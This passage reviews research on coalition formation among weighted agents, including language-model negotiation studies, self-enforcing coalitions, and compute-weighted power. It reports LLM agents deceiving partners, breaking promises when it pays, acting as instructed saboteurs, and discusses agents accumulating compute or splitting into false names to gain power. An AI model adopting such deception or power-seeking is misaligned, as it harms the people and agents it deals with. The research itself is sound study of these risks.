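Another 107 people played 594 games in groups of four people and one program. As proposers, the program that used the extended index and the one that used Shapley–Shubik earned significantly more than people did, but the one that used Banzhaf did not. People who proposed to other people asked for 39 points on average and earned 27.9 once refusals were counted.

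When someone else proposed a coalition, all three programs accepted any offer of at least 5 points. The Banzhaf program still averaged 36.2 points in the coalitions it joined, while the other two averaged about 30. A gap of several points between programs may therefore reflect the games they happened to play more than the index they used.

The coalitions give mixed support to Riker's size principle. In 23 per cent of the coalitions that people formed, the proposer could have dropped someone and still won, and 16 per cent included all five players. Poor information can't explain this, because everyone knew the weights. The extra members didn't provide insurance either, because a single refusal was enough to defeat a proposal.

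The programs never included a member they didn't need. Mash and colleagues proved that if players are more likely to accept larger shares, an offer with the highest expected gain never includes an unneeded member. Dropping that member removes one possible refusal and frees its share to improve the offer to another partner.

People also misjudged one another's power. In 41 per cent of their offers, they offered a weaker partner more than a stronger one or offered equally strong partners different amounts, and most of these offers failed. In one game, the players had weights of 6, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and a coalition needed a total weight of 10. The player with a weight of 1 asked for 30 points and offered 15 to the player with a weight of 6. The proposer was a null agent, because no coalition needed its weight to reach 10. The player with a weight of 6 had a veto, because the others had only 7 between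 them.

A program that followed bargaining theory exactly did much worse than people. It used Baron–Ferejohn reasoning, but with a three-round limit that everyone knew about. By this calculation, if A, B, C and D are equally likely to propose, D should offer A a coalition and keep 62.5 per cent of the prize in the first round, 75 per cent in the second and nearly everything in the third.

In the actual games, the program asked for an average of 48 points in the first round, 58 in the second and 90 in the third. Only 21 per cent of its proposals succeeded, all in the first round. It averaged 10.7 points as a proposer, compared with 22.2 for the people in the same games. The program made only 28 proposals, but the gap is large, and a plausible cause is that people often refuse low offers. In the earlier games, 35 per cent of people had refused offers of 20 points or less. An agent in D's position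 is therefore unlikely to get the full advantage of proposing first if its partners are people.

### Agents that learned from one another

Bachrach and colleagues tested groups made up entirely of programs, so no player started with a human sense of fairness. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts without a strategy and adjusts its behavior according to the rewards it receives. Five agents played the team-formation game described at the start, with a quota of 15 and weights drawn from a bell curve around 6. The researchers left out any set of weights that gave all five agents equal power. Each agent learned separately over 500,000 games, and they then tested the group on weights it had not seen.

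To judge how well the learning agents negotiated, Bachrach and colleagues replaced one of the five with a programmed bot. The bot chose a winning team at random and divided the prize in proportion to either the members' weights or their Shapley values. It evaluated offers by the same standard. The learning agents averaged 0.203 of the prize, compared with 0.178 for the bot that used weights and 0.185 for the one that used Shapley values.

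The learners' advantage is about 14 per cent over the first bot and 10 per cent over the second. However, 0.203 can't be a plain average of all five agents, because five agents sharing one prize can average at most 0.2 each. It is unclear how the researchers arrived at the figure.

The result also doesn't show that dividing the prize by Shapley value is a poor strategy. The bots chose among all winning teams, so they could include partners they didn't need, and they turned down half the offers that exactly matched the share they calculated as fair. A bot that divided the prize the same way but chose partners better might have done much better. The learners had also trained alongside the Shapley bot and could have learned its weaknesses, but this advantage seems to have been small. The bot's average rose only from 0.185 to 0.188 when it faced learners that had trained with the weight-based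 bot instead.

Across 20 sets of weights, each agent's average share was usually close to its Shapley value. The match was weaker when power was very unequal, because strong agents out-earned weak ones by less than the Shapley value predicted. The match improved in a second set of games with more even weights.

This suggests that A would average less than half the prize in the running example, even though its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/2. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts 40 per cent for A, so the agents' departure from the Shapley value need not be a mistake. But bargaining theory can also predict that stronger agents will get more than their Shapley value. For five agents with weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5, Bachrach and colleagues calculated that the two heavier agents should each expect about 31.5 per cent of the prize in a ten-round game, compared with a Shapley value of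 30 per cent.

Different teams and different ways of dividing the prize can produce the same average share. A could average 40 per cent by taking 80 per cent of the prize in half the games, or 50 per cent in four games out of five. The match with the Shapley value is therefore evidence about long-run earnings but not about who joins whom.

The researchers tested whether the match was weaker in unequal games because the agents' neural networks were too small to work out who had power. An even smaller network, trained on examples labelled with the correct Shapley values, predicted the values for new games well. When the researchers gave the negotiating agents the Shapley values directly, the agents still departed from them in the same way. Difficulty calculating power therefore did not explain the weaker match. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that the agents either failed to find a strong strategy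 for this kind of bargaining or settled on a different outcome because their partners kept changing.

They also moved the game to a grid of 15 by 15 squares. To form a team, agents had to walk to the same colored patch and each demand a share of the prize. The game ended when the agents on a patch had enough combined weight to meet the quota and their demands added up to no more than the prize. For example, agents with weights of 7 and 8 could meet the quota of 15 and share a prize of 7 units by demanding 3 and 4. Average shares again followed the Shapley values closely, even though the agents could no longer make direct offers.

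An agent's share depended partly on its starting location, which power indices don't take into account. When the researchers moved the heaviest agent's starting point away from the patches, its share fell sharply, even though its weight and the quota stayed the same, because the others had more time to form a team without it. AI agents with slow connections could lose out in the same way if the first complete deal wins.

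Bachrach and colleagues warned that independent learners may never settle on stable strategies. Suppose A learns that D will accept a small share. D may then learn to hold out for more, A may turn to C, and D may have to lower its demand again. Each agent responds sensibly to the others, but the group keeps repeating the cycle. The researchers averaged their results over 200 separate training runs, which can give a steady figure even if the agents in each run are still changing. A single deployed group of learning agents is only one such run, so its agents may behave quite differently from the average.

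### Language models in six-party negotiations

Training on human text shapes how language models negotiate. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a building project, such as an airport. The agents had to choose among several options on each of five issues, which allowed 720 possible deals. Each agent had a secret score for every option and a minimum total it would accept.

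A deal passed if at least five of the six parties reached their minimum. These had to include the party leading the project and the party funding it, so both had a veto. This rule is equivalent to a weighted voting game in which these two have a weight of 2, the other four have a weight of 1, and the quota is 7. Each veto holder has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for each of the others.

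Each party, though, received its own score for the final deal rather than a share of a fixed prize. It received this score whether or not it had supported the deal, and a better choice of options could raise several scores at once. The games therefore test whether agents can form a large enough coalition, but not the predictions about how they share the gains. After 24 turns, the leader proposed a final deal, and the software compared it with each party's minimum instead of holding a formal vote.

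With the best prompt, six GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81 per cent of games, compared with 20 per cent for six GPT-3.5 agents. With other prompts, GPT-4's rate fell as low as 15 per cent. In mixed groups, a weak model did the most damage when it held a strong position. The success rate fell to 50 per cent when only the leader used GPT-3.5, and to 62 per cent when the parties that stood to benefit from the project used it. Everyone did worse when the leader couldn't find a deal that the others would accept, even though the leader had a veto, which the theory assumes is an advantage.

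The researchers then told some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks by isolating another party. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these tests with two other models. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a passing deal.

| Behavior | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
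|---|---|---|---|
| All compromise | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| One greedy party without a veto | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Greedy leader | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two greedy supporters of the project | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur with a set target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy party without a veto reduced the number of deals among GPT-4 agents but increased it among the other two models. In the reproduction, deals rose from 11 to 16 out of 20 games with GPT-4o mini and from 17 to 19 out of 20 with Qwen. These increases could easily be due to chance, and so could GPT-4's fall from 81 to 57 per cent. The effect of a greedy leader is more consistent, since deals fell with all three models, though by only two games with GPT-4o mini. The leader can block any deal and writes the final offer, so it is in the best position to ruin a deal by asking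 for too much.

In both studies, the greedy party got a higher score than when it compromised. By contrast, players in Miller and colleagues' experiment often left out the strongest player because its vote cost too much. The agents in the six-party games could also have made a deal without the greedy party's approval. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that its stubbornness led the others to make concessions earlier. The other agents had instructions to compromise and treat any acceptable deal as better than none, so they may have been unusually easy to exploit.

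Sabotage also had less effect on the number of deals in the reproduction. GPT-4o mini agents reached deals more often when one of them was a saboteur, possibly because its behavior made it obvious whom to leave out. Abdelnabi and colleagues had noticed that other agents in the original games often sided with the majority against the saboteur. The saboteur was more successful when it had a set target and wanted the same things as the two veto holders. Together they could push through a deal that lowered the target's score, so an agent with little power of its own can do a lot of harm by joining the right partners.

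The reproduction also casts doubt on the games as a way to rank models. Mistral-Small reached a deal in 80 per cent of the original games but in none of the games in a different version, where Qwen still reached a deal in 80 per cent. A simple program, in which each party changed options in a random order until it reached its minimum score, succeeded in 63 per cent of the original games, more than GPT-4o mini. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found errors in the original scoring. If the leader's final proposal was unreadable, the software used the leader's last readable one. The software also lowered the leader's minimum score by ten points, which made deals easier to reach.

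### When agents know who is blocking a deal

Each six-party game was a single negotiation, so agents had little chance to learn whom to avoid. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the same five agents negotiated 20 times in a row. Each agent had one vote, and a deal needed four votes to pass. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail, but it had to give plausible reasons for its votes.

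If the saboteur always votes no, a deal needs all four of the other agents, so each of them has a veto. The agents did not know this at the start, because a saboteur and an honest agent that bargains hard can vote the same way.

After each negotiation, the agents gave one another trust scores between 0 and 1, which they could use in the next negotiation. Sarker and colleagues tried three methods of scoring. In the first, agents counted helpful and unhelpful acts, and a formula turned these counts into a score. In the second, agents followed a fixed list of criteria, such as how often an agent's refusal had been decisive. In the third, they chose their own criteria. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, the agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments, depending on the method and model.

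This knowledge alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Sarker and colleagues then gave some agents explicit advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal when agents used Grok-4.1-Fast with its reasoning mode on and chose their own criteria for trust. The two columns also come from different sets of negotiations.

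| Information | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores only | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Scores and advice | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Random scores and advice | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Advice worked best when the scores were informative, so the extra instructions alone don't explain its effect. In another test with one hard bargainer, the researchers gave advised agents the trust scores that agents without advice had formed. The deal rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the method. The agents without advice therefore already had the information they needed but had not used it well. With two hard bargainers, the increase was much smaller and not statistically significant.

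The benefit also depended on the model. With some methods, Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok, but it gained less from advice. When there were two hard bargainers, none of its scores or advice significantly increased the number of deals.

A power index assumes that agents know when their votes are pivotal, but some agents acted as if they didn't. An agent that expected the saboteur to refuse a proposal sometimes treated it as lost and refused it too. One wrote of "the deal's failure regardless of my vote". The deal needed only four of the five votes, so it could pass without the saboteur, and this agent's vote would decide the result if the other honest agents accepted.

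Other agents understood that a deal was possible but held out for a better one. One turned down an offer worth 77 points to it because it was aiming for 92. When agents had no advice on using trust, between 47 and 64.5 per cent of negotiations ended without a deal, although the four honest agents could always have found one that suited them all. The students in Miller and colleagues' study also struggled to agree when a deal needed everyone's consent, so this problem isn't unique to language models.

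Agents can also make the opposite mistake and accept too little. Almost every theory of coalitions assumes that an agent will refuse a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal would. When GPT-5.4-Mini negotiated with its reasoning mode off, 99.5 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, but in 67.8 per cent of those deals at least one agent accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning on, that figure fell to 14.7 per cent. For Grok-4.1-Fast, it fell from 45.9 per cent to zero. Extra reasoning may not win an agent a larger share, as earlier experiments found, but agents seem to need some reasoning before the standard predictions apply.

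### Testing votes in proportion to compute

None of these experiments gave language models unequal voting weights based on compute, and no other published experiment seems to have either. The agents in Sarker and colleagues' study had equal votes, and the vetoes in the six-party games came from the parties' roles. The agents in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* differed in skill, but not in how much they added towards a quota.

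A first experiment could use the running example, with four agents holding 41, 24, 20 and 15 units, a quota of 51, a fixed prize and binding agreements. All four should use the same model with the same limit on reasoning, since Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents took more from weaker ones. A second experiment could then measure the effect of skill by assigning stronger and weaker models to different positions.

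The agents should also play the equivalent game with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3. If A prefers D in the first version but chooses each partner equally often in the second, the agents are responding to the amounts of compute, as Gamson's theory predicts, not only to power.

To separate poor calculation from poor bargaining, the researchers could ask each agent beforehand which coalitions can win and whether its vote is pivotal in them. In another set of games, they could give the agents the correct answers. If the agents did better with the answers, that would point to a problem with calculation. If the results stayed the same, the agents would be more like the ones Bachrach and colleagues studied, whose behavior hardly changed when they knew the Shapley values.

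Instructions need to be worded as carefully as the weights are set. An agent told to compromise may give away its advantage, and even one told to maximize its own share may be too agreeable. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, argue that the training that makes language models helpful and neutral also prevents them from sticking to partisan positions. They used further training and relevant documents to build agents that could play political actors in coalition talks. Agents that bargain over compute also need to be willing to refuse a bad offer, though they don't need political convictions.

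Twenty games for each set of conditions would be too few. If A chose its partner at random, it would choose D a third of the time on average, but in 20 games the figure could easily be anywhere from about 13 to 54 per cent. If A in fact preferred D and chose it half the time, about 65 games in which A chose a single partner would give a good chance of distinguishing that preference from random choice. The games would also need to vary, because a model that receives the same prompt and always picks its most likely response could repeat nearly the same negotiation 65 times.

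Telling an agent that it has 41 units only tests how it responds to a number. A more realistic experiment would give each agent control of real processors and set a job that needs at least 51 units. Coordination losses could change which coalitions win, so the researchers would need to measure what each coalition can run before comparing the agents' choices with any of the theories.

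## Checking whether the coalition holds without enforcement

Gamson's prediction that A joins D depends on A keeping its word. Once the two have won, A has 41 of their 56 units. If they also settle later disputes by majority, A can expel D and keep the whole prize. D should expect this and refuse to join.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out which coalitions survive this kind of reasoning. A version appeared in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. A typical case is a junta, whose members have no court to turn to when their colleagues move against them. AI agents are in a similar position if the system they run in doesn't enforce their deals.

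### Coalitions that no subgroup would break

In the model, a subgroup Y can take over a coalition X and expel everyone else if it has more than half of X's weight:

w(Y) > ½ × w(X)

Expelled agents lose their share and their weight, and the remaining members can vote again. No agent can make a binding promise not to use a majority later. Each agent cares only about its share in the final coalition. As in Gamson's theory, that share is larger when the coalition has less total weight.

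A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that has a majority of its weight and is itself self-enforcing. The definition refers to itself, but only to smaller coalitions, so we can apply it from the bottom up:

1. Every single agent is self-enforcing, because it has nobody to expel.
2. A pair is self-enforcing only if neither member has more than half of its weight.
3. For each group of three, check whether any single agent or self-enforcing pair inside it has a majority. If so, the group fails.
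4. Continue with larger groups in the same way.
5. Among the self-enforcing coalitions that have a majority of the whole group's weight, the lightest one forms.

A subgroup that has a majority but isn't self-enforcing doesn't threaten the coalition. Its weaker members know they would be expelled next, so they won't take part in the first expulsion.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this procedure gives a single answer unless some weights are tied. They reached the same answer from a game in which agents propose expulsions and vote on them. Under majority rule, a pair fails unless its members are exactly equal, because the heavier one can expel the other. Groups of three or more can hold, so Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

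A stable coalition also can't safely admit one more agent. Either the old members together outweigh the newcomer and can expel it, or the newcomer outweighs them and can expel them all. If all agents have nearly equal weights, the only self-enforcing sizes up to fifteen are 1, 3, 7 and 15.

### Why the other three leave A out

The table applies the procedure to A, B, C and D. It omits BC, BD and CD, which each have less than half of the total. These pairs would fail anyway, because the heavier member of each has a majority within it.

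| Coalition | Total weight | Half of it | Heaviest member | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 65 | 32.5 | A, 41 | No |
| AC | 61 | 30.5 | A, 41 | No |
| AD | 56 | 28 | A, 41 | No |
| ABC | 85 | 42.5 | A, 41 | Yes |
| ABD | 80 | 40 | A, 41 | No |
| ACD | 76 | 38 | A, 41 | No |
| BCD | 59 | 29.5 | B, 24 | Yes |
| ABCD | 100 | 50 | A, 41 | No, since BCD can take over |

Only ABC and BCD survive. B and C belong to both, and they prefer BCD, which has less total compute and gives each of them a larger share of the prize. B gets 41 per cent in BCD and 28 per cent in ABC, while C gets 34 per cent and 24 per cent. The model therefore predicts that B, C and D will form a coalition and that A will get nothing, despite having more compute than any of them.

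A is too strong to be a safe partner. B and C are the only pair that can restrain it, because their combined 44 units exceed its 41. A can't solve this by offering D a larger share, because it could go back on that offer too.

B and C have 44 of the coalition's 59 units, enough to expel D and divide its quarter of the prize between them. But C votes to keep D, because without D, B would have 24 of the remaining 44 units and could expel C. D likewise won't help expel B or C, because whichever one remained would outweigh D and could expel it.

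### How impatience weakens the coalition

C protects D only because C cares about what happens after D is gone. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin considered impatience in a later paper, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009). A simple version of the four-agent example shows how impatience can matter.

Suppose the coalition divides a new prize in every period, in proportion to compute, and can expel members once per period before dividing it. Let δ be the value an agent places on a payment in the next period, relative to the same payment now. D gets 15/59 of the prize in every period if BCD holds. If it helps C expel B, it gets 15/35 once and then nothing, because C expels it next. D prefers to stay if

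(15/59) / (1 − δ) > 15/35

which is true when δ is above 24/59, or about 0.41. The corresponding threshold for C, if B invites it to expel D, is 15/59, or about 0.25. In each case the threshold equals the share of the agent they would expel. As the agents become less patient, the first member at risk is therefore B, the largest, because removing it frees the most for the others.

We can also read δ as the chance that the coalition will still exist next period. An AI agent that expects to shut down after its current job has little reason to care who would be expelled later. In the extreme case where D cares only about the current period, Gamson's comparison applies and A is again the better partner, provided that D receives its share before A can expel it.

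### The same winning coalitions can lead to different results

This model needs the agents' actual compute as well as the minimal winning coalitions, because compute determines who could dominate whom after a win. In each group below, the quota is 51, A is an apex agent, and the minimal winning coalitions are AB, AC, AD and BCD, so each power index gives the same values for every group.

| Compute of A, B, C and D | Coalition that forms | Agent left out |
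|---|---|---|
| 41, 24, 20, 15 | BCD | A |
| 41, 30, 15, 14 | ABD | C |
| 48, 29, 14, 9 | ABCD | None |

In the second group, B has more compute than C and D combined. C and D can't trust B any more than they can trust A, so the coalition BCD fails. But A and B can share power with one small agent, because that agent and B together have more compute than A. They choose D because it has one unit less compute than C.

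In the third group, every set of three has a member that outweighs the other two, so all four stay together. A, B and C could outvote D, but A would then have 48 of the remaining 91 units and could rule alone. B and C therefore need D's nine units to stop A from doing so. This is an exception to Riker's size principle even though everyone knows the weights.

The outcome also depends on the share of weight needed to expel a member. If a group needs more than 60 per cent both to win at the start and to expel members later, BCD falls just short with 59 units. A still dominates every pair it could join, but it can no longer take over a group of three. ABC, ABD and ACD are all self-enforcing. ACD is the lightest, so A replaces B under the stricter rule.

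### Whether an expulsion is possible at all

A can expel D from AD only if it no longer needs D's compute. In the model it doesn't, because each new vote counts only the remaining members. This assumption fits a group that controls its own membership, such as agents that decide who may use a shared system and who may vote on its rules.

It doesn't apply to a computation that needs 51 units throughout. A has only 41, so expelling D would stop the job. AD is then safe from this threat until the work is done, although A could still refuse to pay D afterwards.

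The threat of expulsion is also much weaker if the expelled agent can join the other side. If D kept its 15 units and its vote, it could join B and C, and the three of them would outweigh A.

### Whether language-model agents keep their promises

The model assumes that agents will break any promise when doing so gets them more in the end. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models treat deals that nothing enforces. They ran more than 1,100 games of a simplified version of *Risk*, a board game of territorial conquest. Each of the four players had a secret goal of controlling two regions of the map, and the first to succeed won. Players could negotiate in private, agree not to attack each other and send each other troops, but they could also break any agreement.

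Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI agents. The researchers then ran agent-only games from the same starting positions, drawing the agents from six models of varying strength. They also separately tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

Reliability was measured by the follow-through rate, the share of a player's commitments that it kept. GPT-5.2 read each negotiation and listed the explicit commitments, and a program checked the player's later moves against them. The deception rate is the share of negotiations in which GPT-5.2 judged that an agent had misled its partner. That judgment relied partly on the agent's recorded private reasons, so the rate could not be measured for people, who left no such record.

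| Players | Follow-through | Deception | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | – | 41.5% |
| Mixed agents | 70.2% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 31.2% | 44.6% |

The paper's abstract calls people significantly less reliable than language-model agents, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. The gap of about five percentage points between people and the mixed agents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

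The comparison isn't exact either. People played against three agents, while the agents in the comparison games played against one another. The two groups also made different promises, with the mixed agents promising troops about six times as often per deal as people did. A player can deliver troops on its next turn, but a promise not to attack may have to last until an attack becomes tempting. This may explain some of the difference in reliability.

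Agents that keep their agreements can also be dishonest. Gemini kept more of its commitments than the mixed agents did but misled its partners more often. In a further test from 162 starting positions, the researchers told agents to use deception when necessary. The deception rate rose from 21.1 to 83.0 per cent, while follow-through fell only from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent, so an agent can evidently do most of its misleading without breaking an explicit deal. The instruction also raised the win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent, which gives anyone who wants their agent to win a reason to add it.

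For the four-agent example, the biggest gap in this evidence is that the follow-through rate weights every commitment equally, regardless of what the player could have gained by breaking it. D needs to know what A will do when A can take the whole prize at no risk, and D can't infer that from an average of 70 or even 78 per cent across all kinds of promises.

### When breaking a promise pays

Other experiments varied the incentive directly and found models much less reliable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six classic one-round games. The researchers told each model what every player, including itself, had publicly promised to do, and the model then chose its action in private. On average, models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases. In games with only two possible actions, they broke a promise more than 70 per cent of the time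 when they could gain by it. But the researchers had assigned the promises, and a model may be less likely to keep a promise it didn't make itself.

The follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed this problem by letting groups of five agents write their own announcements over ten rounds and rate each other's trustworthiness after each one. How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take on a cost. Across games, GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent.

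Broken promises helped the group in some cases and hurt it in others. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents usually said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but they did it by ordering the expensive meal, and everyone earned less.

Experience sometimes made agents more honest. In the restaurant game, all Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises rose from 10 per cent at first to more than 30 per cent by the fifth round. Repeated dealings can therefore help a coalition hold, but they don't guarantee that it will. Mixing models adds another risk, because some treated announcements as commitments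 and others treated them as empty talk. This led to gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

Alliances seem to restrain some agents even when they could profit from betrayal. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play *Diplomacy*, a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest. OpenAI's o3 clearly outperformed Kimi-K2 when players couldn't talk, but had no clear lead when they could. The researchers suspected that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. They also found that attitudes towards a player usually worsened as its army grew. This fits the prediction that the others will be wary of A, though most opponents were copies of one small model.

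*Agent Island* (2026) comes closer to the model's setting because its players vote one another out of the game. In one round, a player reviewed its agreements before voting. It ruled out voting against its oldest ally, which had kept its word, and was unsure whether a pact made with another player in the previous round still applied. It voted against a third player, a member of a rival bloc with which it had no firm agreement. This is only one player's reasoning, but the pact affected the vote even though nothing enforced it.

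### Who gains from enforcement

A reputation can discourage betrayal only if it follows the agent into later deals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable reputation to protect. Its remedy is to have agents negotiate and sign contracts. It also reports that language-model agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings, and A and D are in such a setting.

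A contract between A and D would have to fix their shares and prevent A from expelling D, for instance by requiring D's consent to any change in membership. If the prize is a single payment, it would be simpler for a third party to hold it and release both shares at once.

| Agent | Share if deals are enforceable (AD) | Share if they are not (BCD) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 41% |
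| C | 0% | 34% |
| D | 27% | 25% |

On these predictions, A has the most to gain from enforcement, even though it's the agent that enforcement would restrain. B and C would lose everything under enforcement and should oppose it. If the four agents voted on whether to make their deals enforceable, A would cast 41 units in favor, and B and C would cast 44 against. D would decide the vote, though its share is almost the same either way.

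## Checking what happens when weights change

A political party keeps the same seats until the next election. It can split in two, but Aziz and colleagues describe parties doing so before an election, when their supporters can divide between the halves. An AI agent, by contrast, can spend its gains on more processors, copy itself, merge with a partner or deplete its resources between one decision and the next. *Dynamic Weighted Voting Games*, by Elkind, Pasechnik and Zick, gives the example of agents whose weights change as they use up resources on their tasks.

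Learning can change which coalitions are able to do a job, even if no agent's hardware changes. If better software cuts the job from 51 units of compute to 44, B and C can then do it without A or D. If the job shrinks to 41 units, A can do it alone.

Experiments tend not to test what happens when weights change. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, six agents had fixed capability profiles, and coalition formation started over with each question.

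### Reinvesting the prize

Suppose the prize in each round is 20 new units of compute, which the winners keep and use in later rounds. A decision needs more than half of the current total, so the threshold rises by 10 units per round. The table compares two alliances that win every time. A and D split the prize 2:1, while B, C and D share it equally.

| Rounds won | Total compute | Half of it | A's compute, if A and D win | B and C's compute, if B, C and D win |
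|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 41 | 44 |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 54.33 | 57.33 |
| 2 | 140 | 70 | 67.67 | 70.67 |
| 3 | 160 | 80 | 81 | 84 |

After three wins with D, A has 81 of the 160 units and can decide everything alone. This makes D a null agent, even though its share of all compute has risen from 15 to 22 per cent.

If D joins B and C, it loses its influence even sooner, without anyone expelling it or breaking a promise. After two wins, B and C together have 70.67 of the 140 units and no longer need D. A and D together have 69.33, so D can't win by going back to A either.

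The size of the prize changes the number of rounds needed for a majority, but not the total winnings needed. A gets its majority once it and D have won more than 54 units between them, and B and C get theirs once the three have won more than 36. With prizes of 5 units, A needs eleven rounds, and B and C need eight. If A and D share in proportion to compute, as Gamson assumed, A needs only two rounds with 20-unit prizes.

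D could protect itself by insisting on half of every prize. The threshold rises by 10 units per round, so if A also gains 10, it always stays 9 units short of half. Half of the prize is much more than D would get under the usual sharing rules, which give it between 25 and 33 per cent in a coalition with A. A might look for a partner that would accept less, but B and C have the same reason to be careful, because either of them would also give A a majority after three rounds of splitting prizes 2:1.

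In theory, D can also succeed by switching sides. Each win with D takes A 3.33 units closer to a majority, and each win by B, C and D sets A back 10. These wins have the opposite effect on B and C's joint majority. If D alternates between the two alliances, neither A alone nor B and C together ever reaches half, and D gets a payoff every time. But the others would have to keep taking D back, knowing that it will leave again.

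Under Gamson's theory, this kind of switching happens without any planning by D. A and D form the lightest winning coalition in the first round, and A grows to 55.6 units. Any winning coalition that includes A is then heavier than B, C and D together, so those three win the second round. If the agents keep choosing the lightest winning coalition and sharing in proportion to compute, the first five winners are AD, BCD, AC, BCD and AD. A finishes with 41.4 per cent of all compute, almost the same share it started with.

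### Whether the same partners keep winning

D's influence is therefore at risk mainly when one alliance wins repeatedly. An experiment in *Persistence of power* suggests that rules can encourage this. In one version of a repeated bargaining game, the proposer was chosen at random in each period. In the other, a successful proposer kept the role as long as a majority supported it. Theory predicted the same outcomes in both, but the second led to more stable coalitions and less equal shares.

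In other models, past gains directly determine future power. *The Emergence and Persistence of Oligarchy* (Hwang and Jeon, 2021) studies repeated bargaining in which each outcome sets the players' voting weights, their chances of proposing and the policy that stays in force if talks fail. When players value future gains as much as present ones, one or two of them end up with the power. If the players start with fairly equal shares, they prevent one player from ruling alone but not two from ruling together.

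The result depends on whether past gains increase a player's voting power, its chance of proposing, or both. *Dynamic Models of Endogenous Political Power* (Jeon, 2013) compares these three cases. If past shares determine both votes and the chance of proposing, and the players are farsighted enough, two of them end up dividing everything equally, unless one was already a dictator. If past shares determine only votes, either one ruler or a small group can emerge. If everyone keeps one vote but past shares determine the chance of proposing, a single player takes over permanently. Giving AI agents equal votes therefore does little to prevent one from taking over if the platform lets rich agents make most of the offers.

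Losers fare worse in these models than in the four-agent example. In Jeon's first case, weights follow shares of an earlier prize, so a player who got nothing has little with which to recover. In the four-agent example, A still has its 41 units after a loss. This makes recovery easier and is part of the reason alternating coalitions can keep the four agents in balance.

No published model seems to cover learning agents whose compute depends on the coalitions they joined before. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sketches part of one, in which agents would learn when to change the coalition during a task based on progress, disagreement and the remaining budget. The paper leaves this for future work because it is hard to tell which changes in a long series contributed to the result. Learning agents may not settle on stable strategies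 even when weights are fixed, so changing weights will probably make them even less predictable.

The nearest test may be *Diplomacy*, the board game in which Duffy and colleagues found that language models became warier of players with growing armies. Each power starts with three or four of the 34 supply centers and needs 18 to win outright, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025). Each player's number of military units is adjusted yearly to match its centers, according to *DipLLM* (2025), so an alliance that takes territory this year can have more units next year. But supply centers are limited, so later gains usually come from another player, whereas the losers in the compute example keep everything they had.

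### One agent under two names

An agent can also change the game without gaining compute, by dividing its weight between itself and an invented agent. This is called false-name voting. Aziz and colleagues studied whether it increases an agent's total share when shares are set by a power index. The table gives each agent's Shapley–Shubik value at a quota of 51, summed over all the names it uses.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
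|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A splits into 21 and 20 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| B splits into 12 and 12 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| B splits into 12 and 12, and C into 10 and 10 | 2/3 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |

Splitting A's units into 21 and 20 under separate names hurts A. Any three of the five names can then win, but no two can, so A loses its special position. No other split into two whole-number parts raises A's total either.

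B does better by splitting, because A can win with either half. B's total rises from 1/6 to 1/5, although A gains even more. C can do the same. But if both split, each ends up with 2/15, less than the original 1/6, and neither can do better by going back to one name on its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma for B and C, and A benefits from it. D can't use the same strategy, because A needs at least 10 units from a partner and D's 15 units are too few to make two such partners.

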